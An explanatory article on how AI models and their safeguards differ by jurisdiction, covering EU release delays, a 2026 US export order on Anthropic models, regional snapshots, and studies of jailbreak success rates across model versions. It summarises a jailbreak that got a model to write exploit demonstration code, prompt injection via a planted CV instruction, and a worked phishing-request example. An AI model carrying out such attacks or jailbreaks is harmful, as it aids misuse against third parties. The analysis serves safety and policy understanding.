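# Safety consequences of deploying different AI model versions in different jurisdictions

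## What a regional version of an AI model is

A regional version of an AI model is a version of the model, or of a product built on it, that a company offers in a particular jurisdiction and that differs from what it offers elsewhere. The difference is easy to miss because people in most countries reach a chatbot or coding assistant through the same website, under the same name. A user in one country may get last year's model, or this year's model without a filter that runs in a neighboring country, with no indication of this on the screen.

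Regional versions matter for safety because developers test a particular combination of parts, and people in another country may be using a different one. How much this matters is harder to establish because few researchers have measured regional versions directly. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from older models, models with altered safeguards, or ordinary software such as phone apps and operating systems.

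### The parts of a deployed product

The core of the product is its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. A snapshot is one fixed, dated set of weights. Developers produce weights in two broad stages, a long main training run and then post-training, which shapes behaviour, including what the model refuses. The effects of post-training are stored in the weights, so a company that wants different post-training in two countries has to run two sets of weights, or at least one set with an adapter (a small set of extra trained numbers) attached for one of the countries.

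The other parts of an AI product are separate from the weights. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the company places before each conversation. Classifiers are separate models that check requests or answers and can block them. Product features include web search, memory of past chats, the ability to operate other software, and age checks. Monitoring means keeping records of use and checking them for abuse. A company can change any of these for one country without changing the weights. A safeguard, meaning anything that reduces harm from a model, can be in any of these parts or in the weights.

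Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, draw the boundary in much the same place. They define a model as the trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them, and a system as one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. An adapter is part of the model, while a system prompt, a database that the model consults, and the setting that controls how random the answers are are outside it. Filters are harder to place because a filter can be a trained classifier with its own parameters, but Sun and colleagues treat the filters that a provider bundles with a model as parts of the system.

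Companies use the term more loosely, often selling the whole bundle as "a model". Sun and colleagues point out that the terms in company documentation have also changed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, issued a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onward. A company can therefore claim to offer the same model in every country when the weights are the same but much of what surrounds them differs.

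In June 2026, the US developer Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable, the public version, had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that would lift the biology safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November successors. These are not regional versions, because access depends on whether Anthropic has vetted an organisation and not on where its staff live, but a company could vary safeguards by country in the same way.

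Changing a model's safeguards for a region can also take little work. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety design for small language models, keeps moderation rules and thresholds in settings that the deployer controls. The deployer can revise these safeguards without retraining the model, or replace the model and keep the safeguards. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, someone other than the developer may supply the parts around the model, such as moderation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which presents an open-weight model for Indian languages, advises deployers to add moderation "appropriate to the jurisdiction and application", but leaves the decision to them.

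Even with the same classifier set to the same threshold in both cities, a company could protect its users in Lucknow less than its users in London. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on English miss content in Hindi, and completely miss content that mixes Hindi and English in Latin letters.

### Four kinds of difference

Regional differences come in four kinds:

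- A model that arrives late or never. The company offers it in some countries and not, or not yet, in others.
- An older snapshot kept in service. Users in a region go on getting weights that the company has already replaced elsewhere.
- A model retrained or filtered for local law. The company changes what the model will discuss, in the weights or with a filter on top, because a government requires it.
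- The same model with different safeguards. The weights match, but a classifier, an age check or a monitoring rule runs in one place and not in another.

The kinds of regional version overlap considerably. When a new model reaches a country late, an older snapshot usually stays in service there in the meantime. If the company had no model there before, people go without or turn to another supplier, whose safeguards may be better or worse. A filter for local law can work like any other classifier, but its purpose is to block what a government forbids, whether or not the material would hurt anyone.

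A country can also move from one kind of regional version to another. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data for training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures for users, a change that did not necessarily alter the model's weights. Sun and colleagues note that the remedy applied to the service, while the disputed data may already have been embedded in the model.

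### How a company decides which version a user gets

The most obvious test is the network address, which gives a rough location for the connection. It gives the wrong result for travellers, for staff whose employer routes traffic through another country, and for anyone who deliberately disguises their location. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that people with accounts from supported countries may have trouble logging in while abroad. It adds that some still get an "unsupported country" error after they return home, and suggests clearing the browser's cookies or trying another browser. So a location test can stay wrong well after the person has moved.

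The country registered to an account is steadier. Google, for instance, associates each account with a region in its terms of service. But the registered country can become outdated when somebody emigrates, and users can sometimes choose it. When Apple was withholding its Apple Intelligence features from the EU, people could get them by creating an American App Store account, according to heise online's *Apple devices from China*. Billing details are harder to fake but no more accurate about where people are. OpenAI blocks customers who use payment methods from outside its list of supported countries, and a rule like that would also block an immigrant in a supported country who still pays with a card from a home country that isn't on the list.

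Some companies combine tests. Under Apple's rules, Apple Intelligence does not work on a device bought in mainland China, wherever the owner is now. On a device bought elsewhere, it stops working only if the owner is in mainland China and has an account registered there. The purchase test can affect tourists. 9to5Mac reported on a reader who bought an iPhone while visiting China and found no sign of the features after leaving.

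Nationality is the test that has failed most visibly. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Network addresses don't show users' nationality, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify it in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Public access to Fable returned only on July 1, after the government had lifted the order (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded that developers and their customers need to consider internal controls on users' nationality. Until such controls exist, restrictions based on nationality are liable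 to affect all users.

For business customers, a provider can also check ownership. Anthropic found that companies from restricted countries were reaching its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, which pass a location test. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. This rule excludes the subsidiaries, but it also shuts out their staff in supported countries, and it depends on ownership records that may be layered or out of date.

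Two further tests involve almost no check on the user. The first is inference residency, a guarantee some customers buy that the model will run on their content only on computers in a chosen region. These customers and their own users get whichever models the company has installed there, so a person in Brazil whose app runs on servers in Frankfurt gets the Frankfurt version. The second is the licence on an open-weight model. It can exclude people or firms in a given country, but the model file works just as well for someone who ignores the licence.

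Even a correct regional test does not show which weights answer a particular question. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever Fable 5 fell back to an older model, and said this happened in under 5% of sessions. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting, and that the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%. An ordinary user is therefore unlikely to notice a regional difference.

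### What a vulnerability in a model is

In ordinary software, a vulnerability is usually a mistake that someone can find and correct. The standard example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the user's text separately from the command, so the database can never treat the text as an instruction.

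Language models have no such place to put the fix. In prompt injection, the nearest equivalent to SQL injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model will process, such as a line in a CV telling a recruiter's software to approve the candidate. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance is misleading. A model takes in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give less weight to instructions inside documents or by marking the documents as data. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate the problem the way programmers eliminated SQL injection. In that case, developers can only reduce how often attacks work and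 how much damage they do.

A vulnerability in a model is therefore better understood as a tendency to produce a harmful result some of the time when given certain kinds of input. Researchers measure it by the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that produce that result. The rate depends on which attacks they try, which language they use, and how many attempts they allow.

An attack that rarely works on a single try can still be likely to succeed if it is repeated many times. If each try works with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per try, that is about 63% after a hundred tries. Real attempts are not independent, and monitoring may stop an attacker early, so the actual chance may differ.

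Fixes are also measured as rates. The June order against Fable 5 came after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The company considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. This is a good result for a model, though a software vendor would normally be expected to fix a bug completely and without breaking working features.

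Jailbreaks differ in severity as well as in how often they succeed. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report, and several less capable ones could find them too, so the jailbreak added little to what an attacker could already do. The company has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to discover and to turn into an attack. If two regional versions have the same jailbreak success rate but one runs on a much more capable model, jailbreaking that one could do much more harm.

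### One request, two versions

Take an invented company with one assistant, sold under one name in countries A and B. All the figures are made up.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | September | January |
| Phishing requests the weights comply with | 2 in 100 | 10 in 100 |
| Phishing requests the classifier catches | 90 in 100 | 30 in 100 |
| Records of use | Kept for 30 days | Deleted at once |

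The classifier is the same in both countries, but the company trained it mostly on A's language.

A user in each country makes the same request in the local language. An ex-partner has changed the password on a shared photo account, and the user wants a message that looks as if it comes from the photo service, so that the ex-partner will type the password in again. In country A, the network address shows where the user is, and the server adds the system prompt. The classifier then scores the request above its threshold, so the request never reaches the weights, and the app shows a short refusal with a link to the photo service's account recovery page.

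In B, the steps are the same up to the classifier, which scores the request too low to block it. The request then reaches the January snapshot, which would refuse nine times in ten but this time writes the message.

Over 1,000 such requests, A's version produces 2 harmful answers (10% of requests get past the classifier, and the model answers 2% of those), while B's produces 70. Giving B the September snapshot would cut that to 14, and giving it a classifier that works in its own language would cut it to 10, so the better classifier helps slightly more here than the newer model. These figures assume that the two layers fail independently. In practice, wording strange enough to get past one layer is probably more likely to get past the other, so the true numbers would be higher.

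A journalist who tried the request once in each country would most likely see two refusals and conclude that the versions were the same. Someone who rephrased it forty times would have about a 95% chance of getting the message in B, compared with roughly 8% in A. The company would also have a month to notice the forty attempts in A.

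## Why companies release different versions in different places

Frontier models are expensive to train but cheap to copy, so companies normally want to sell them everywhere on the same day. When a company doesn't do this, the usual reason is a law in the country receiving the model. In 2026, orders from the developer's home government also became an important reason.

### How often models reach Europe late

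*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has the fullest count of delayed and withheld releases. It lists 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, compares their availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the US, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

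There were 68 cases of a model being held back from one of the two markets. That is roughly the sum of 11% and 7% of 375, so a model held back from both probably counts twice. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the cases mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where a company had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text models. The UK has much the same data protection law as the EU but had fewer delays. The researchers attribute this to the EU enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applies to language models.

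They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the test was weak because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and regulators could not yet enforce them. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, enforcement was due to begin in August 2026 for new models and in August 2027 for existing ones. The extra year could give a company a small reason to keep an older model in service in the EU.

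Of the four companies, Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and about 15% in the UK. The most capable models were rarely delayed. The UK never waited for the model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking of general ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web app version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first. EU developers could build on Opus from the same day as American developers, so European consumers might have used it through another company's app, with whatever moderation that company had added.

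Delays have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that reached the EU or the UK late. They suggest this is because companies had set up proper compliance departments and had more reason to sell widely, and because regulators had made the rules clearer.

The count has limits that matter for safety. It treats a minor update and a flagship model as one release each. It leaves out all Chinese developers and Apple, which held back its AI features in the EU. Most public information about why a model was late is what the company chose to disclose. Most importantly, a release date does not show whether the EU and US versions differed. The 89% of models that reached the EU on time may have had the same safeguards as in the US, stricter ones or weaker ones.

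Companies have continued to stage releases since the GovAI data ended. Meta released the version of its assistant that runs on Muse Spark, its 2026 model, on existing Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses in the US and Canada. A limit like this may have nothing to do with regulation, since companies often start with the markets and languages they know best.

### The choice a new rule creates

When one jurisdiction adds a rule that others don't have, a company selling there can follow the rule everywhere, make a regional version that follows it, or leave the market.

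The law professor Anu Bradford named the first outcome the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 paper and developed the idea in a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. Her observation was that companies often apply EU rules worldwide, without any other government asking them to, because a single product is cheaper to make. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, broke the decision into its costs. In a simplified form, a company will offer one version everywhere when

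D > L + V

Here D is the cost of maintaining a second version, L is the revenue the company would lose elsewhere because customers there like the compliant version less, and V is the extra running cost of complying elsewhere, such as paying more human reviewers. Siegmann and Anderljung also count the fixed cost of meeting other countries' own rules. The company decides at the same time whether to stay in the market, and it stays if its profit there is larger than the fixed cost of complying plus the smaller of D and L + V.

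A hypothetical company has a voice assistant that can tell when a user is upset, and one region bans this feature. Complying costs 20 million a year in lawyers, testing and engineering, regardless of the number of customers. Dropping the feature worldwide would lose 25 million in revenue elsewhere and add 5 million in running costs, for a total of 30 million (L + V). If the regulator accepts a filter that switches the feature off, a second version costs 2 million. If the regulator requires a model that never learned the skill, the company has to train a separate one for 80 million.

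| Yearly profit in the region before these costs | Cost of a second version | Best choice | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 2 million | Regional version | 38 million |
| 60 million | 80 million | One version everywhere | 10 million |
| 40 million | 2 million | Regional version | 18 million |
| 40 million | 80 million | Leave the region | Nothing (staying would lose 10 million) |

Legal uncertainty works like another cost. If the company in the first row thinks there is a one in ten chance of a 400 million fine, launching now has an expected cost of 40 million, which is more than the year's profit of 38 million. If it expects the regulator to clarify the rule within six months, it does better to wait and earn about 19 million in the remaining half year. Such delays are probably the most common form of "withdrawal" for AI models, and legal uncertainty would explain why they became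 rarer as regulators clarified their rules.

Whether a company releases different versions depends mostly on how early in development the change has to be made. Siegmann and Anderljung call a change near the start of development "early forking". A rule about training data may require the company to collect new data and train again, in which case it loses the savings from using one large model in many products. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself as a machine requires only a line of text on the screen. Siegmann and Anderljung's example of a cheap late change is Tesla's software update, which reduced what Autopilot could do in Europe but not elsewhere.

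The cheap changes to an AI model are mostly to the parts outside the weights, so if cost were the only factor, companies would probably use the same weights in most countries and vary the safeguards around them. Adjusting a finished model through post-training costs more than changing the safeguards but far less than training a new model. Once a company has the tools and processes to make one regional version, it can also make the next one more cheaply. These are all inferences from costs, and nobody has counted how often companies choose each option.

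Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to spread beyond Europe, particularly the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, robustness and cybersecurity for uses the Act classes as high-risk. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, large enough that few big companies would leave. They also noted that regional industries don't spread rules. EU chemicals regulation spread abroad through multinational firms, but EU metals regulation stayed within the EU.

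Their model assumes that a product that satisfies the EU also satisfies everyone else. This assumption fails when governments impose conflicting requirements, for instance when one requires an assistant to withhold information whose disclosure another protects. The company then can't meet both sets of rules with a single version, even if having one would save it a lot of money.

### Meta's Llama models in the EU

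Meta chose to withdraw only in part. In May 2024 it told Europeans that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they filled in an objection form. The Irish Data Protection Commission said the plan violated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Meta paused it. That July, Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model (which could process images as well as text) in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

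Meta planned to release its multimodal model in the UK but only a text-only model in the EU. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, Meta suggested that the GDPR itself was less of a problem than the time EU regulators took to interpret it. *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns* reports that the company had already pulled generative models from Brazil after the country's data protection authority struck down part of its privacy policy.

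Llama is an open-weight model, so Meta had to exclude Europeans through the licence terms rather than by declining to serve them. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to the multimodal models from anyone domiciled in the EU and from any company with its principal place of business there. The terms for Llama 3.2 had the same clause, and Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reports that the model's pages on the hosting site Hugging Face also carried a notice disallowing access in the EU.

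But the clause exempts end users of products that contain the models. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build an app on multimodal Llama and sell it to Europeans, and may even have developers in its EU office do the work. However, those developers are not allowed to use the model for personal projects.

A start-up in Madrid cannot build on the model, but its customers can buy an app containing the same weights from a firm in California, with the safeguards that firm has chosen. The exclusion therefore did little to protect Europeans from any flaw in the model. It may have made flaws slightly harder to find, because a researcher in the EU who wants to test the weights privately has no licence to do so, although Meta considers requests for prohibited uses case by case.

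Meta has since moved towards closed models. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as available through Meta's own apps and website, with a programming interface for selected partners at launch. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can limit the model to certain countries far more effectively than it can with a licence.

### Prudence or pressure

Meta says it withheld the model because the legal position was unclear. Google and Apple have given similar explanations for their delays. Apple held back Apple Intelligence in the EU over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products and services. Apple said this requirement could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. In September 2024 more than 50 companies, including Ericsson and Spotify, asked for clearer rules in an open letter drafted by Meta. European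 firms like these have little reason to help American competitors pressure regulators with insincere complaints.

Oona Lagercrantz, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, reports that many European policymakers believed the companies were deliberately slowing their releases to undermine the new rules. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's competition chief, took Apple's delay as an open admission that Apple wanted to disable competition where it was already strong.

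A third position is that the delays are real but worthwhile. Věra Jourová, the commissioner who led work on the GDPR, told CEPA that Europe might get a technology "one, two months, half a year later" and be surer that it did people good. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI study, gives more weight to the downsides of delay. In a statement quoted in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, he asked policymakers to consider delayed access when they design and apply AI regulation.

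The GovAI figures don't show whether a company was being careful or putting pressure on Brussels, because it would cite regulation either way. The pattern of the delays is more informative. They most affected models that handle images, sound and video and models trained on personal data, where companies had the most reason to fear the GDPR. A company that only wanted to apply pressure would have no particular reason to delay its text models less. Most of the products that CEPA lists were also released eventually, including Apple Intelligence and OpenAI's voice mode.

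Caution therefore seems to explain most of the cases, though not necessarily the most publicized ones. Meta announced its refusal before the model was public, while it was in dispute with the Irish regulator over training data. It could have had a real legal concern and also thought that publicizing it would be useful.

The delays did not necessarily make Europeans safer. Google agreed to more transparency and more user protections for its AI models in Europe, so some delays ended in a version with more safeguards. But waiting could also have left people less safe if they used an older or less protected product in the meantime, and the GovAI study did not examine what they used.

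### The US order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick told the company it would need a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

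The letter covered "deemed exports". US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order applied to foreign customers living in the US and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick relied on powers meant to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence. A June 18 letter to the Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, called this a significant new use of export controls.

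Officials and Anthropic disagree about the reason for the US government's directive to suspend access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the administration, Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow, amounting to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The company added that recalling models over findings like this would halt new releases across the industry.

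Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at the Commerce Department, gave the government's fullest public explanation at a congressional hearing in July. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body, for the technical assessment. But Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. The centre may have thought the safeguards were strong but the remaining risk was still too high, since Fable runs on the same underlying model as Mythos and a better jailbreak might have given users access to much more dangerous abilities.

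Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not check users' nationality. It could not have built a separate version for US citizens that evening at any price. If the order had been based on location, Anthropic could probably have kept the models running for people in the United States, because it already blocks some countries.

Users could still use every other Claude model. Most went back to an older one such as Claude Opus 4.8, which was less capable and, by Anthropic's account, less well protected. Anthropic had called Fable's safeguards substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model, and with Fable it had begun requiring that customer data be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. The abilities described in Amazon's report also remained available after the shutdown, since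 even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration that Fable had produced. Nobody has published a measurement of whether misuse rose or fell while Fable was off.

The organisations that used Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software also lost access to it. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

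Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the recipients to Fortune (2026) as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". For a few days, the government permitted some use of Mythos 5 while Fable, which had more safeguards, remained unavailable. That makes sense if the main worry was who could use the model, because Anthropic knew who the Mythos users were.

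On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. He cited an evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", the risk that they would reach the wrong users. Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own services and was to follow on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. By then Anthropic had restored Mythos to a set of US organisations and was still working with the government on access for the others, including its partners abroad. As a result, access to Mythos differed by country, at least for a time, although the order had been based on nationality.

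Fable was also slightly different when it returned, because it had the new classifier. Anthropic warned that some routine coding and debugging would fall back to Opus 4.8 in the near term, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing.

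The government can do the same again quickly. Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and requires no public rule. Kessler testified that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

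### China's export controls

China also controls exports of technology. In August 2020 its government added personalised recommendation technology, the kind that picks videos for TikTok's users, to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. Similar controls could produce regional versions of AI models, for example if China required a licence to install a model on computers abroad but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app.

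Under such a rule, a customer in Jakarta could keep using a Chinese company's newest model over the internet. But a bank there that wanted the model installed in a local data centre might have to wait for a licence or use an older model that the Chinese government does not restrict.

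## Whether older versions are less safe

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest documented case of a region that has older model versions than others. OpenAI offers inference residency for ChatGPT in the United States, Europe and the Emirates, and only the Emirati option limits which models customers can use.

In late August 2026, the only model available under the Emirati option was GPT-5.2, then more than eight months old, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) had presented it in December 2025 as the company's most capable series for professional work, but the newer GPT-5.6 family had been out since July 9. The gap then grew. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 models reached the company's work and coding tools on September 22 and ordinary chats on October 7. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra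 on October 26 but excluded it from the Emirati option. By late November, OpenAI had made the GPT-5.6 family available under that option but listed no GPT-6 model.

Eligible organisations on OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu plans can choose this arrangement if they also store their data in the Emirates. OpenAI says the restriction on Terra depends on "where inference runs, not your location". A student in Dubai with a personal account could use GPT-6 in October, while a bank employee in the same city might still have been using GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.6 because the bank wanted its customers' data processed inside the country. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* quotes OpenAI's regional head of enterprise, who presented the option as support for institutions that need "stronger regional assurances".

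No published test shows that the Emirati version is less safe than the one OpenAI serves elsewhere. In November the Emirati version still lacked workspace agents and "dots", OpenAI's agents that have their own cloud computers and keep working between conversations. An attacker who hijacks an agent like that can do more damage than one who tricks a chatbot, so an organisation without agents is probably safer in this respect. It is still exposed to prompt injection, though, because web search remains available.

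### What changes as a snapshot gets older

A snapshot's weights stay the same, so if an old model becomes riskier, it is because its circumstances have changed. Attackers publish and trade jailbreaks, and an old snapshot stays vulnerable to every jailbreak that worked on it unless the company blocks that jailbreak with a classifier. The company can train its next model to resist the attacks it has seen, but this doesn't help people still using the old one. The time they wait for a particular fix is the patch gap. Eventually the company ends support, and its staff have little reason to keep testing the old model or adjusting classifiers to its weak points.

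An older model may also be safer in some ways. It is usually less capable, so a successful jailbreak gives the attacker less. If jailbreaks succeed half as often on a newer model but each harmful answer does three times as much damage, the older model does less harm overall. The company has also learned from months of use where the older model fails, and that model has none of the regressions that a later update may have introduced. The company can also use its latest classifiers and monitoring with the older model.

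Researchers have mostly measured how often attacks succeed on successive versions, and much less often how much damage a successful attack could do. Their results are therefore only a partial measure of how safe each version is.

### Newer models resist published attacks better

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 published attack methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families. It applied each method to 60 harmful questions and counted an attack as successful only when the model understood the question and answered it completely. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models than on older ones, most clearly within a single family.

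This is the best evidence that an old snapshot is riskier, but the test favours newer models. Their developers may have trained them against these methods, many of which were already public. The old snapshot's weakness still matters for a region that uses it, since unskilled attackers are most likely to try published methods.

Huang and colleagues also found exceptions in which smaller models had lower attack success rates than larger ones because they couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions and gave off-topic or incoherent answers. An old model could be protected in the same way, at least until somebody finds a simpler attack.

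In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works across many harmful requests in that area. They needed about 10 minutes on the earlier system, where a publicly known weakness was enough, and more than 7 hours on the later one, where they had to develop a new attack.

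The Institute does not name the two systems or call them versions of one model. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the roughly 40-fold change happened "between model generations", which makes the figure sound more like a comparison of successive versions than it is. If the two systems came from different companies, they would differ in much more than age.

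The UK AI Security Institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and it saw much less progress outside biology. It credits the progress in biology to additional layers of protection, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

More capable models are not necessarily better at resisting attacks. The Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so the scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

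Current models from different companies can differ more in safety than successive models from one company. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) tested four current models under identical conditions for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A region that can't get one company's newest model might therefore be safer staying on that company's older model than switching to a rival's latest.

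### Updates that made models easier to attack

Several studies have found updates that made models less safe, so a region with an older version is not necessarily worse off.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compared four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. An automated search, run three times against each generation, built a separate collection of attacks each time, starting from a standard set of 400 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success if another language model judged the answer harmful and not a refusal. Mitra also sent each generation the 400 requests unchanged. The table gives attack success rates, including those for the two topics where the rates changed most.

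| Generation | All attacks | Cybercrime | Misinformation | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | 21.3% | 70.4% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 19.0% | 47.2% | 16.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 33.7% | 83.3% | 79.6% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | 12.3% | 1.9% | 52.8% | 4.6% |

By this measure, a country still using Gemma 2 in 2025 would have had a safer model than one that had upgraded to Gemma 3, but a country still using Gemma 3 in 2026 would have had a more dangerous model than one that had upgraded to its successor. Anyone worried mainly about misinformation would have been better off with Gemma 2 than with either later version.

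All three Gemma 3 runs had higher success rates than any Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 run, but with only three runs per model, a separation this complete would occur by chance one time in ten. Mitra therefore does not claim statistical significance, and withdrew such a claim made in an earlier version of the paper. The judging is also somewhat unreliable, since a larger model agreed with 34 of the 46 "harmful" verdicts that Mitra rechecked. However, Gemma 3's success rate also rose on the plain requests, so the rise is less likely to be an accident of the search.

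The cause is unknown. Gemma 3 was the first generation to handle images, and Mitra suspects that the change disrupted earlier safety training, but Gemma 4 also handles images and did best of all. The models also grew from 7 billion parameters to 31 billion, so they differ in size as well as age.

Anthropic's models show a similar reversal on a much larger set of requests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used automated attacks to try to get Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later point release Fable 5.1 to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. Each request was tried with two families of attack, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. Five judge models from different companies reviewed the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four judges rated harmful. The attacks succeeded in 5.76% of attempts against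 Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1.

So Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst, even though Fable 5 had been a real improvement on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 ranks as the most robust no matter how many judges have to agree. But if one or two judges are enough, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1.

The comparison could exaggerate the decline because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a different model to generate the attacks, as the original was no longer the strongest available. A stronger attacker would make any target look less safe, so it should not explain why the success rate on child safety in one of the two attack families fell from about 10% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. Franco regards the direction of the overall change as sound but its size as uncertain.

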